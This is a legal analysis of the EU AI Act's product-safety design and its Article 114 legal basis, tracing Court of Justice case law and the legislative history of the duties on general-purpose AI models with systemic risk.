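# The EU AI Act's product-safety legal basis and its risk duties for general-purpose AI models

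## How EU product-safety law works and what the AI Act takes from it

The AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), sets common rules for artificial intelligence across the EU's member states. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. Most of its rules concern particular applications of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants. Chapter V covers the general-purpose models that companies build many of those applications on. Its heaviest duties apply to developers of the most capable models, who must assess and reduce dangers such as large cyberattacks, loss of human control over AI, and models helping people make biological weapons.

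Those duties are part of a law with a commercial purpose. According to the first of its recitals (the numbered reasons that open an EU law), the Act aims to improve the functioning of the internal market, in which goods, services, people and capital move freely between member states, while ensuring a high level of protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. Its main legal basis is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which lets the EU harmonise national laws to make the internal market work. Its design comes from product-safety law, and the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, calls it "a product safety legislation at heart". The Act does not define catastrophe, which here means harm on the scale of mass casualties or a permanent loss of control. Whether a law with this basis and design can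 support duties to prevent catastrophe therefore depends on how far its other concepts extend.

It also depends on distinguishing internal-market law, product-safety law and consumer protection, which people often confuse. Internal-market law removes differences between national rules that get in the way of trade. Product-safety law governs the products on sale and protects anyone they might injure, whether or not that person bought them. Consumer protection covers people who buy or use goods and services for private purposes, and much of it (unfair contract terms, misleading advertising, refunds) has nothing to do with injury. All three apply in a toy shop, but they don't always overlap. The product laws listed in the European Commission's *New legislative framework* cover civil explosives and marine equipment, which few people buy for the home, and weighing instruments, where the usual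 concern is a false reading rather than injury. Recital 9 of the AI Act also names consumer protection and product safety separately, as existing law that the Act complements.

### One toy, from essential requirements to recall

The New Legislative Framework is the EU's common template for product-safety laws. The EU adopted it in 2008, and it now consists of a regulation on accreditation, a regulation on market surveillance and a decision containing model provisions that legislators copy into each new product law. It contains no rules about any particular product. The framework is easiest to understand by following one product through it, such as a painted wooden train.

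The train falls under the 2009 Toy Safety Directive until 1 August 2030, when a new toy regulation with the same basic sequence takes over. The directive begins with essential requirements, which set the result a toy must achieve and mostly let the manufacturer choose how to achieve it. The train must not endanger the health or safety of children, or of other people such as parents. According to the European Commission, the requirements cover physical and mechanical, flammability, chemical, electrical, hygiene and radioactivity risks. The rules on chemicals are unusually exact. The directive itself sets limits for 19 elements, such as mercury and cadmium, and bans 55 allergenic fragrances, with some exceptions.

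The size below which a loose wheel becomes a choking hazard is given in a harmonised standard, not in the directive. A harmonised standard is a technical document that a European standards body, CEN or CENELEC in the case of toys, writes at the Commission's request. Experts from industry, public authorities, consumer groups, trade unions, environmental organisations and universities work out the content. Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026) puts the average time for drawing up a standard and complying with it at six years, which the Commission proposed in October 2026 to cut to four.

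Manufacturers don't have to follow these standards, but they have a strong reason to do so. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a toy that conforms to the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must start by assuming that it meets the essential requirements. Article 15 of the new toy regulation, reproduced in Eduverse's *Conformity, CE marking and the digital product passport*, limits the presumption to the requirements that the standard covers. A toy train that passes a flammability standard therefore has no presumption about the lead in its paint. *Presumption of conformity*, from KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety in standardisation, warns users that even a published standard may omit something that matters. Authorities can still act against a toy that turns out to be dangerous, even if it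 has the presumption.

The manufacturer then demonstrates that the train meets the requirements, through a procedure called conformity assessment. It analyses the hazards and compiles technical documentation on the design and the tests. If harmonised standards cover all the relevant risks and the manufacturer has applied them in full, it may verify the train itself. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, an independent testing organisation designated by a member state, which examines the train and, if satisfied, issues a certificate. In either case, the manufacturer then puts the CE marking on the train. The marking is the manufacturer's own declaration that the train meets the essential requirements, and no public authority grants it.

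Public authorities do most of their work after the toy has gone on sale. In market surveillance, national inspectors take products from shops, warehouses and ports and check them. If the toy's paint sheds lead, they can order the manufacturer to correct the fault, withdraw the toy (stop supplying it) or recall it (get it back from the families who already own it). They can also alert the other member states. Toys were the second most notified products in the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous consumer products in 2023, according to the Council of the EU. This suggests that manufacturers' declarations need checking, although a ranking of alerts doesn't show how often toys fail.

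The sequence works tolerably well for a train because people know how trains hurt children. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) describes the usual method in established sectors. The manufacturer identifies each hazard, grades its severity and likelihood, and uses both to decide whether the risk is tolerable or needs further reduction. If some risk remains, the manufacturer must show that it has used state-of-the-art measures and that the benefits outweigh that risk. In medicine, for instance, it can draw on clinical literature and long practice. Pouget and Zuhdi also observe that product-safety law has traditionally concentrated on health and physical safety. The reliance on past experience and the focus on physical harm both matter for AI, because some of the feared harms have no track record from which to estimate a likelihood, and others are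 not physical.

The framework may soon change. The Commission evaluated it and found it effective for industrial products, but questioned how well parts of it still suit digital goods and complex supply chains. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reports that the Commission plans to review the framework and the rules on standardisation and market surveillance, collectively called a European product act.

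### What the AI Act regulates

The Commission lists thirty laws as aligned with or based on the New Legislative Framework's template, including the AI Act and the laws on lifts and fireworks. This is accurate for part of the Act. Recital 9, which ties the Act to the framework, refers to rules for high-risk AI systems but does not mention general-purpose models.

Article 5 of the Act prohibits some uses of AI outright, including harmful manipulation of people's behaviour and scraping facial images from the internet to build recognition databases. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the package of amendments usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended the prohibitions in July 2026 to systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and systems that produce child sexual abuse material.

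The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems resemble those for toys. High-risk systems are AI systems inside products that already fall under safety legislation, such as medical devices, and stand-alone systems for sensitive purposes, such as hiring people or detecting exam fraud. Before marketing a high-risk system, its provider (the company that develops it, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name) must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, document the system, arrange human oversight and make the system accurate, robust and secure. The provider must then complete a conformity assessment and affix a CE marking. As with toys, the requirements are broad, and standards bodies have to fill in the details.

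The AI Act's reliance on technical standards, which it takes from product-safety law, has already run into trouble. The Act requires, for example, that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system. Pouget and Zuhdi contrast such language with the Commission's detailed rules for HIV tests, which set the number of experiments, who should run them and the scores a test must reach. They predicted in March 2024 that AI standards of comparable quality would be hard to write, partly because engineers cannot check a machine-learning system component by component as they can with conventional software. They also found that standard setters were unwilling to decide how much risk to fundamental rights is acceptable, because they felt they had neither the expertise nor the authority. In the 2026 amendments, the European Union postponed the main high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027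 for stand-alone systems, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for systems in regulated products, citing late standards and delays in setting up national authorities among its reasons.

Article 50 also imposes transparency duties. Providers of chatbots must ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine, and providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text must mark the output as artificial. The Act sets no new requirements for AI systems outside all these categories.

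Chapter V, which covers general-purpose models, falls outside this scheme. The Commission's draft of April 2021 contained no duties for these models. Smuha recounts that legislators added them after generative AI spread quickly, especially after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training content, with some relief for open-source releases. If a model poses systemic risk, the Act's term for a risk specific to the most capable models, its provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack.

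### Models and systems

The rest of the Act mostly regulates systems, so the boundary between a system and a model determines which rules apply. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce results, such as a forecast, a piece of text or a decision, that can affect the physical or digital world. A general-purpose AI model is one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be integrated into many different systems. This definition excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before marketing them. A model is a component that needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on GPT models.

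Suppose the toy company now makes a talking bear. Toy law governs the stuffing, the seams and the battery. The software that listens and answers is an AI system. If the toy company sells that system under its own name, it is the system's provider and has transparency duties. Whether the system also counts as high-risk depends mainly on whether a malfunction would endanger the child's health or safety and whether toy law requires a notified body to examine the bear. The company probably did not train the language model that composes the answers, but rents access from a developer that supplies the same model to banks, hospitals and programmers. Chapter V applies to that developer. Inspecting the bear is unlikely to reveal whether the model can also help someone plan a cyberattack.

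National authorities supervise most AI systems, but the Commission alone supervises providers of general-purpose models, through a department called the AI Office. Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office also supervises many of the systems that companies build on models from their own corporate group.

### How much of product law reaches the models

The table compares the elements of the toy's journey with what exists for general-purpose models. The supervisory powers in the last rows come from Chapter IX of the Act, which sets out how Chapter V is enforced.

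| Element of product-safety law | Counterpart for general-purpose models |
|---|---|
| Essential requirements | The duties in Articles 53 and 55 |
| Technical documentation | Yes |
| Harmonised standards | Possible; a voluntary Code of Practice serves until they exist |
| Presumption of conformity | Only from a harmonised standard or from common specifications, which the Commission adopts itself |
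| Conformity assessment | None |
| Notified body | None |
| CE marking | None |
| Market surveillance | Supervision by the Commission through the AI Office |
| Withdrawal and recall | The Commission can request either |

Chapter V therefore has the first and last steps of the sequence but lacks most of those in between. The provider has duties, and the Commission can intervene if it breaks them, but the Act prescribes no certification step between finishing a model and selling it. A toy has to pass more formalities before sale, although the toy maker can often do the verification itself, and the provider of a model with systemic risk has to test it whether or not anyone certifies the result. More importantly, a toy maker that verifies its own product does so against a published standard with legal effect, while a model provider has the Code of Practice. In recital 41 of the 2026 amendments,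 the legislators noted that such codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity.

### When the model duties apply

The duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, while models released since then must comply from the day they reach the market.

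The 2026 postponement of the high-risk rules did not change these dates. The result is a little odd for a law based on product-safety legislation, because the Commission can already enforce the chapter that departs furthest from the product-safety template, while the main high-risk requirements, which follow it most closely, will not apply until December 2027.

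## Internal-market competence: what Article 114 permits and where it stops

Under the principle of conferral, the EU may legislate only where its member states have given it the power in the treaties. Every EU law therefore needs a legal basis, meaning a treaty article that authorises it. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, can annul a law that has the wrong one.

The EU treaties contain no article on artificial intelligence and none that gives the EU a general power to prevent catastrophes. The closest is probably Article 196 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, on civil protection. It lets the EU help member states guard against natural and man-made disasters but rules out harmonising their laws on the subject, so it could not support binding duties on AI companies.

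The legislators based the AI Act on Article 114. Recital 3 explains that diverging national rules could fragment the internal market, so the EU should prevent "divergences hampering the free circulation, innovation, deployment and the uptake of AI systems". The recital also names Article 16, the treaty's article on personal data, as the basis for a few rules on police use of AI, such as remote biometric identification. Chapter V's duties concerning biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control depend on Article 114 alone.

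Article 114 is unusually flexible. Branka Marusić (2025), in *The Role of Article 114 TFEU in Balancing Fundamental Rights*, calls it a functional competence because it sets a goal (a working internal market) without listing the subjects on which the EU may legislate to reach it. The EU has used it to regulate phone chargers, cigarettes and guns. *Competing European Values under the Spotlight of the AI Act* (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2024) notes that the EU has also used it for laws mainly about democracy, such as the European Media Freedom Act. Slater's *Scope of EC Harmonising Powers Revisited* reports some lawyers' criticism that lawmakers and judges have together given the EU unlimited power over matters that still belong to the member states. But the Court has enforced a limit at least once, in a case about tobacco advertising.

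### From tobacco adverts to firearms

In 1998 the EU adopted a directive, based mainly on what is now Article 114, that banned almost all tobacco advertising and sponsorship. The ban covered posters, cinema adverts, and parasols and ashtrays in hotels. Its main exception was advertising at the point of sale, which Germany put at 2% of the industry's advertising spending. Germany asked the Court to annul the directive. It argued that there was almost no cross-border trade in tobacco-branded parasols to protect, and that the directive's real subject was public health, where the treaty excludes harmonisation.

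In 2000 the Court of Justice annulled the EU directive banning tobacco advertising and sponsorship. According to its press release, *The Court Annuls the Directive on the Advertising and Sponsorship of Tobacco* (2000), health could be a decisive factor in an internal-market law, provided that the law really did improve the market. The directive failed this test. Banning adverts on ashtrays did not help anyone trade in ashtrays, and products that complied with the directive were not guaranteed free movement, since member states could keep stricter rules. The distortions of competition between advertising firms were too small to justify the ban. *Germany v Parliament and Council* (2000) thus established that the EU has no general power to regulate the internal market. A partial ban, for instance on sponsorship, would have been lawful, because differing national rules had led organisers to move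 sports events from one country to another. The EU later adopted a narrower ban, which the Court upheld in 2006.

In 2007 the EU capped what mobile operators could charge for calls made and received abroad. Four operators challenged the caps in the English High Court, which referred the question to the Court of Justice (The In-House Lawyer, *ECJ rules on the validity of the Roaming Regulation*). The Court upheld the caps in *Vodafone*, although a price cap looks more like consumer protection than market integration. Its press release, *The Roaming Regulation is valid* (2010), describes the caps as a measure in the interest of the internal market. Because roaming charges had stayed high for years and member states seemed likely to impose their own price limits, the EU could act before they did.

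In 2014 the EU banned cigarettes with a "characterising flavour", such as menthol. The tobacco companies objected that national rules on menthol in particular did not differ and were not about to. The Court of Justice rejected this in *Philip Morris Brands SARL and Others v Secretary of State for Health* (2016) because the legislators were free to treat all flavours as one category. Some member states had lists of permitted or prohibited flavourings, and others had no specific rules. International guidelines also encouraged governments to restrict flavourings but left them to decide how. The Court thought it foreseeable that national rules would diverge further. It also explained that the 2014 directive's packaging rules were valid, unlike the advertising ban, because member states could no longer keep out tobacco products that met the common requirements.

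The firearms case is the most useful one for AI. After terrorist attacks in Paris and Copenhagen, the EU tightened its 1991 firearms directive, against the votes of the Czech Republic, Poland and Luxembourg (EU Law Analysis, 2020). The 2017 amendments banned civilians, with some exceptions, from having certain semi-automatic weapons, including long guns with magazines of more than ten rounds. The Czech government asked the Court to annul the amendments. It argued that their only aim was to fight terrorism and crime, and the treaty excludes harmonisation in crime prevention much as it does in public health.

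In *Czech Republic v European Parliament and Council of the European Union* (2019), the Court of Justice dismissed the action. The judges read the amendments together with the 1991 directive, which had set common rules on guns so that member states could stop checking for them at their shared borders. Legislators who have validly harmonised a subject may adapt the rules to new circumstances, which the Court said included the growth of terrorism and cross-border crime. It added that common safety rules for goods are essential to the internal market, and that guns endanger the public as well as their users.

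Put together, the judgments give a test with four parts:

1. National rules differ, or will probably come to differ, in ways that obstruct trade or appreciably distort competition.
2. The EU measure removes or prevents that problem.
3. If it does, another public interest, such as health or security, may be decisive in what the measure contains.
4. The measure is proportionate, meaning that it suits its aims and does not go beyond what they require.

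The treaty supports giving other public interests this weight. Under Article 114(3), the Commission must start from a high level of protection in its proposals on health, safety, environmental protection and consumer protection, and the Parliament and the Council must pursue the same objective. The EU therefore need not adopt the weakest national standard when it harmonises. But Article 114(3) governs the level of protection only in laws that already qualify as internal-market measures. It gives the EU no separate power to legislate on safety, so even a very large danger to the public does not meet the test unless there is also a problem in the market.

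### Whether Chapter V passes

Chapter V is most vulnerable to challenge because there is little evidence that member states would have passed conflicting rules. Recital 3 of the AI Act mentions that some had explored national rules, but it refers to AI systems, which Recital 97 distinguishes from general-purpose models. The largest member states also showed little sign of wanting strict laws of their own on these models. In November 2023, late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy jointly argued for codes of conduct instead of binding requirements. In *Philip Morris* the Court relied partly on the Commission's impact assessment to find that national rules on flavourings differed, but the assessment for the AI Act accompanied the 2021 draft and so predates Chapter V.

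The Court requires little justification, however. Marusić points to a 2015 judgment, *Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami*, which held that a law's preamble need only describe the general situation, without naming the member states whose rules caused the problem. The legislators did not have to prove a disagreement about menthol, and the same probably applies to biological weapons. It would be enough that member states were likely to regulate powerful models differently.

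By 2023 that was plausible. That spring, Italy's data-protection authority led OpenAI to suspend ChatGPT there for about four weeks. The example is imperfect because the authority was applying EU data law, not an Italian law on AI, but it shows how quickly a service can become unavailable in one country while its neighbours go on using it. Recital 110 of the Act also mentions international work that had already identified biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. Like the guidelines on flavourings, such work gives governments a reason to legislate without prescribing exactly how. The Court would probably accept this, though the argument is weaker than the one for tobacco, where the differences already existed.

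A challenger could also argue that Chapter V removes no obstacle to trade, because a developer could already sell the same model in every member state and a duty to test whether it helps people make a pathogen only adds costs. On this view, the duty resembles the ban on branded ashtrays. The Act's wording gives this argument some support, since recital 1 bars member states from adding their own restrictions on AI systems but has no equally clear sentence about models.

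A single set of duties with a single supervisor is clearly easier to trade under than separate tests imposed by several governments, which is the relevant comparison. The 1998 advertising directive expressly let member states go further, while Chapter V has no such clause. A government that demanded its own biosecurity test before a provider could sell a model there would therefore face a strong argument that the EU had already settled the matter. A measure also does not have to remove every obstacle to trade. In *Philip Morris* the Court accepted rules that harmonised some aspects of cigarette packaging and left others to national law. Chapter V looks fairly safe on this point.

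The objection that sounds most damaging is that the duty to reduce loss of control was not written to help companies sell chatbots. That is surely true, and it seems legally relevant because the Court looks for a measure's predominant purpose. In *Philip Morris*, the Court also examined the contested provisions one at a time, so a challenger could try to isolate the systemic-risk duties from the rest of the Act.

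That argument failed when the Czech government made it against the ban on large gun magazines, which was also not adopted to help dealers. If a measure addresses a real obstacle to trade, safety may be a decisive factor in the choice of rules. Mass casualties from a pathogen are harm to health and safety on any reading of Article 114(3), and the Court of Justice recognised the fight against terrorism and serious crime as a general interest that legislators may take into account. Loss of human control fits less neatly because it need not involve a criminal, but the feared harm is still injury and death, which product law has always tried to prevent.

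Article 114 supports the duties on catastrophic risk better than it supports much of the rest of the Act, because academic criticism of the legal basis mostly concerns fundamental rights. Marusić calls Article 114 a "strong" basis when a law's objective, content and effects all serve the internal market and the law respects the limits of the EU's powers, and a "weak" one when the law serves the market only marginally and mainly pursues something else. She finds that the Act prevents fragmentation. She also argues that it goes beyond opening a common market and builds a "common regulated market", in which companies must respect values such as non-discrimination. In her view, Article 114 weakens as a basis the more those values become the law's core aim.

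Her doubts carry less weight for Chapter V, which she does not analyse separately, because Article 114(3) lists safety among its interests but not fundamental rights. She also concludes from the addition of Article 16 that Article 114 alone would not have been a sufficient legal basis for the Act's rights protections. That seems too strong, since the legislators invoked Article 16 only for specific rules on police use of personal data. Braun and Harasimiuk, by contrast, call Article 114 the Act's "natural legal basis" in *AI Act*.

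The remaining requirement is proportionality. In areas that involve political choices and complex assessments, the Court of Justice intervenes only if a measure is manifestly inappropriate to its objective, even if a better alternative exists. The difficulties for Chapter V are again the missing impact assessment and the lack of any record of AI catastrophes from which to judge the value of its duties.

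The Czech government raised both kinds of complaint about the gun rules. There had been no impact assessment, and the government said that only one offence in the country in ten years had involved a weapon of the newly banned kind, and that the offence was unintentional. The Court answered that legislators may skip an assessment if the particular situation requires skipping it and they have enough information from other sources. Here they had an evaluation of the old directive, nine further studies and several consultations. According to those studies, virtually all the firearms used in mass shootings in Europe were lawfully held.

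If someone challenged Chapter V, the EU institutions would likewise have to show the basic facts they relied on. They could not produce a comparable record of past harm, and would need to rely on technical studies and expert opinion from before the Act's adoption, because the Court judges a law by what its makers could have known at the time. Later events, including any AI incidents since then, could not make up for missing evidence. But Chapter V is much less burdensome for companies than a ban. A provider may sell even a very dangerous kind of model if it assesses and sufficiently reduces the risks. The Court upheld the prohibition of certain rifles, so it would be surprising if it found a duty to test and protect AI models manifestly inappropriate.

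The argument for basing Chapter V on Article 114 is good but not conclusive. There is a gap in the evidence about national rules on models, and a stricter court than the one that decided *Philip Morris* could count that gap against Chapter V.

### What guns and explosives have in common with models

The EU has used Article 114 more than once to regulate dangerous goods for security reasons. Besides the firearms directive, it adopted Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 on explosives precursors, which are ordinary chemicals, such as the hydrogen peroxide in hair bleach, that people can use to make bombs. The regulation bars members of the public from buying certain chemicals above set concentrations, unless their member state offers licences and they have one. It also requires sellers to report suspicious transactions within 24 hours.

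The firearms and explosives precursors laws both support the view that an internal-market measure may protect people who never bought the product. They also deal with deliberate misuse, whereas toy law is mostly about products that hurt people in normal or foreseeable play. A rifle can kill a crowd without being defective, and a model that gives a terrorist accurate instructions may likewise be working as its users want. Explosives precursors are probably the closer comparison, because most of their uses are harmless and the law is meant to block the dangerous ones while keeping the product available to everyone else.

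The likeness is limited, however, because legislators can't yet list the dangers of general-purpose models in the rules. They can do so for guns and chemicals because the makers know what these products do. The firearms directive, for example, sets limits based on magazine capacity and bans semi-automatic long guns that fold to less than 60 centimetres and still work. Chapter V instead leaves each provider to find out what its model can do. Article 114 gives legislators discretion over method, particularly in technically complex fields, so this approach doesn't make the chapter unlawful. But it makes the burden on each company harder to predict, which a court would have to consider when judging proportionality.

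The precedents are also less helpful on loss of control. Someone has to fire a gun or mix the chemicals, and both laws work mainly by controlling who can get the product. A model that acts against its developer's wishes is dangerous even when only the developer has it. The Court's remark about risks to the public at large is broad enough to cover this danger, but the Court was discussing guns when it made the remark.

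The EU's 2017 gun rules also differ from Chapter V because they amended a directive that had harmonised gun laws since 1991, and the Court of Justice relied heavily on that history. Chapter V had no earlier law on models to amend, so legislators had to justify it as a new measure. If Chapter V is valid, tightening it after an incident should be easier to justify than adopting it was, because legislators will then be amending an existing law.

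### National security

Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. Large cyberattacks and biological weapons are matters of national security, so the article could be read as barring the EU from legislating about them at all.

The Czech government made a similar argument about terrorism, citing Article 4(2), and the Court dismissed its claim without discussing that article separately. The case law seems to distinguish between a state's own security activities, such as running an intelligence service, and rules for private companies whose products might threaten the public. The EU can regulate those companies. The Court also held in *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 judgment on communications data, that a government cannot escape EU law merely by giving national security as the purpose of a measure.

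The AI Act follows this division. Under Article 2(3), it does not affect member states' competences over national security, whoever carries out the work for them. It also excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

Suppose a defence ministry builds a system for planning cyber operations on a model that anyone can buy. The system is outside the Act, but the model's provider still has its duties because it sells the same model to everyone else. The position is less clear if a company trains a model for the ministry alone, because the exclusion for military and security uses mentions systems and not models. A court would probably still treat the model as outside the Act, given the general protection for member states' competences. Chapter V would then not apply, even if the model were more dangerous than any on public sale.

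### How a challenge could reach the Court

A member state can ask the Court directly to annul an EU law, as Germany and the Czech Republic did with earlier laws, but it must act within about two months of publication, plus short extensions. The EU published the AI Act in July 2024, so that period ended in October 2024.

Companies usually go through national courts instead. The roaming and menthol cases both began in English courts, which referred them to the Court of Justice. The tobacco companies sued over the United Kingdom's intention to put the directive into national law, before it had done so, and the Court accepted that the dispute was genuine. A model provider can also contest a Commission fine before the General Court, the EU's lower court, and argue that Chapter V has no valid legal basis. The Commission has been able to impose such fines only since August 2026.

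Scholars have already questioned the Act's legal basis. Writing in November 2025, Marusić discusses several who share these doubts, but she mentions no court case about the AI Act. The two judgments she relies on concern tobacco advertising and trade in seal products.

### Three rules that would test the limits

The easiest extension to defend would be a requirement that an independent laboratory test every model with systemic risk before its provider could sell it. The Court has held repeatedly that an Article 114 measure may impose conditions on the marketing of a product, and toy makers already need a notified body's certificate in some cases. The EU would have to show that the tests were proportionate, which might be difficult if no laboratory could yet measure the relevant dangers reliably. But legislators left a certification step out of Chapter V by choice, not because Article 114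 required them to.

A duty on a model that nobody ever sells in the EU is harder to justify under Article 114, because no product crosses a border. An example is a company in Paris that trains a model and uses it only for its own research. (Whether the Act's present wording covers such internal use is a separate question.) But Article 114 can support rules on more than sales. The firearms directive regulates who may possess a gun, and in a 1991 judgment on waste from titanium dioxide factories, the Court held that the internal-market article was the right basis for rules on how manufacturers operate, because differing environmental costs distort competition. Similarly, if France required expensive security for internal models and Germany did not, a developer's costs would depend on where it worked. The EU could plausibly harmonise those rules, provided the difference in costs was appreciable.

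The argument fails if the company is in California and sells neither the model nor anything made with it in Europe, because there is then no European market for the rule to improve. The model could still cause a disaster in Europe if it escaped its developer's control or someone stole it, but Article 114 does not give the EU power over every foreign activity that might harm Europeans.

A ban on training any model above a given level of capability would be the most doubtful of all. The Court has upheld bans, including permanent ones, but only on particular products within a market that otherwise stayed open. Smokers could still buy unflavoured cigarettes, and the Court described the gun rules as preserving a limited degree of free movement for civilian firearms. The EU could similarly argue that a common ceiling lets every model below it circulate without national restrictions. That argument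 would be much stronger if several member states were about to set different ceilings. If none of them planned a ceiling, there would be no divergence to prevent, and the ban would resemble the tobacco advertising directive. The EU's power to act would thus depend on whether member states were likely to adopt different rules, and hardly at all on how dangerous the models were.

A ban on selling such models would be easier to support than a ban on training them, because it would regulate a product rather than research. But it would protect less against dangers that arise before a sale.

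If Article 114 were not enough, the EU would need another legal basis. *The Good, the Bad, or the Ugly*, an article on digital finance law, notes that the treaties lack a digital competence and considers reviving Article 352, which lets the EU pursue a treaty objective when the treaties have not provided the necessary powers. Article 352 requires the European Parliament's consent and a unanimous vote in the Council, so any one government could block the ban. Article 114 needs only a qualified majority, which is how the firearms directive became law over the objections of three governments.

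## Intended purpose: why a product-safety bill needed a separate chapter on models

In product-safety law, a product's intended purpose usually determines how safe it has to be. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) gives the example of geotextiles, synthetic fabrics that builders use to drain or reinforce the ground. One European standard covers geotextiles for roads and another covers those for dams. A manufacturer therefore has to decide what the fabric will be used for before it knows which tests to run.

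The AI Act applies the same idea to software through the concept of intended purpose. Article 3 defines this as the use the provider intends for an AI system, including the specific context and conditions of use. The provider sets the purpose in its instructions for use, advertising and sales material, and technical documentation. A system's intended purpose can therefore be much narrower than what the system can do.

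Most of the Act's risk classification depends on a system's intended purpose. Annex III lists the sensitive uses that make a stand-alone system high-risk, such as recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring and assessing asylum applications, and describes them by what the provider intends the system for. Intended purpose also affects what a provider must do to meet the high-risk duties. The provider must test the system in a way that suits its purpose and make it accurate enough for that purpose, since mistakes that are acceptable in an app that identifies songs can be unacceptable in a system that assesses migrants.

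This is a sensible way to regulate software that does one thing. The legal researcher Boine and the computer scientist Rolnick argue that the European Commission had such software in mind when it set out its approach in a February 2020 White Paper. One of the White Paper's few concrete examples of harm was racial bias in programs that predict reoffending. The best-known, an American program called COMPAS, calculated its scores from roughly half a dozen facts about a defendant. A regulator can ask whether such a program is accurate enough, because it has one use and might harm a known group of people.

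### One model, three uses

Suppose a developer trains a large language model, and people use it to write recipes, screen job applicants and answer questions about pathogens. The Commission's first draft of the Act, from April 2021, would have treated these uses very differently.

A food company that built a recipe app on the model would have had almost no duties under the bill. Cooking is not on the list of sensitive uses, so the company would only have had to make sure that people knew they were dealing with a machine. Other laws deal with bad recipes that make people ill.

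Under the draft, a software firm that sold the model as a tool for ranking job applications would have had the full set of high-risk duties, since recruitment is on the list. But it would have had trouble complying. The firm would have had to reduce risks through the system's design and show that the training data suited the people it would assess, but the developer had chosen the model's design and training data before anyone thought of recruitment. According to Boine and Rolnick, the high-risk rules assume that the purpose is chosen before the system is built. A geotextile manufacturer can make one fabric for roads and another for dams, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't make a separate model for every use, because the model is meant to serve many uses.

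Someone might also ask the model how to make a virus spread more easily. No provider intends this use, and it is not on the list of high-risk uses. The draft took some account of foreseeable misuse, as product law usually does, but only in managing the risks of systems that were already high-risk. The recruitment firm would therefore have had to consider how people might misuse its tool, but the developer of a chatbot that answers questions on any subject, including virology, would not.

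An honest and specific statement of purpose would not have solved this problem. Boine and Rolnick describe an experiment in which researchers reversed the part of an open-source drug discovery model that steered it away from toxic molecules. The model then proposed about 40,000 possible chemical weapons. Its intended purpose was drug discovery, which was not on the list either.

Loss of control fits the scheme even less well, because a model that acts against its developer's wishes is acting outside any purpose the developer could have written down.

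### Five answers between 2021 and 2024

The Commission's draft said very little about model developers and placed the duties on companies that sold finished systems. Partly to answer complaints that it was over-regulating a young market, the Commission estimated that only 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. The recital on suppliers, quoted in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024), listed "pre-trained models" with software tools and network services, whose suppliers were to "cooperate, as appropriate" with system providers and the authorities. According to Kutterer, the Commission was thinking mostly of narrow models, such as image classifiers, and expected system providers to get the information they needed from their suppliers. But GPT-3, a language model with no particular purpose, had come out ten months before the draft.

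The draft then went to the Council of the EU, where ministers from the member states negotiate, and the Council changed its position twice. In November 2021, Slovenia, which then chaired the talks, proposed a recital stating that general-purpose systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose". This described the problem accurately, but Slovenia concluded that selling such a system should not trigger any duties. Instead, anyone who used one for a sensitive purpose would become its provider and have to comply. Nobody would have been responsible for the question about viruses.

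In May 2022, France, which had taken over the chair, proposed the opposite. If customers might use a general-purpose system for something on the high-risk list, its developer would have to meet many of the high-risk requirements, including risk management, data quality and documentation. The developer could avoid this by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions. Oddly, whether a developer had to examine the risk of its model helping someone with a pathogen would have depended on whether it allowed customers to use the model for high-risk purposes such as recruitment.

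By late 2022, the governments disagreed too much to settle how the high-risk requirements should apply to general-purpose systems. Under the Czech presidency, they kept the principle that some of the requirements should apply, but left the Commission to decide how after a consultation and an impact assessment. Developers could still avoid these requirements by excluding high-risk uses. The text was ready in November. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and ministers still adopted the text on 6 December.

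The European Parliament had moved more slowly, which Kutterer sees as an advantage because it gave members time to take account of the new models. On 14 June 2023 Parliament adopted amendments with separate duties for "foundation models", meaning models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A developer would have to identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, involve independent experts, and document any risks it could not reduce. It would also have to ensure that the model had appropriate levels of predictability, "corrigibility" (roughly, how easily people can correct it) and other qualities.

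Parliament's amendments were the first of these texts to make developers clearly responsible for how their models could be misused. A model that could help someone misuse a pathogen poses a foreseeable risk to health, whatever its instructions for use say. However, the duties applied to every foundation model, including open-source ones, and Parliament put them in the part of the Act on high-risk uses, where they did not fit well. Kutterer reports that the duties divided the political parties.

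France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules of this kind in a joint paper in November 2023, while Parliament, the Council and the Commission were negotiating the final text. They proposed that developers follow codes of conduct and publish "model cards" describing what their models could do, with no penalties at first. They objected partly because of cost, but they also argued that the Act was supposed to regulate applications of AI, because the risks come from how people apply the technology and not from the technology itself. France and Germany also had promising developers, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, which had lobbied against strict rules on models.

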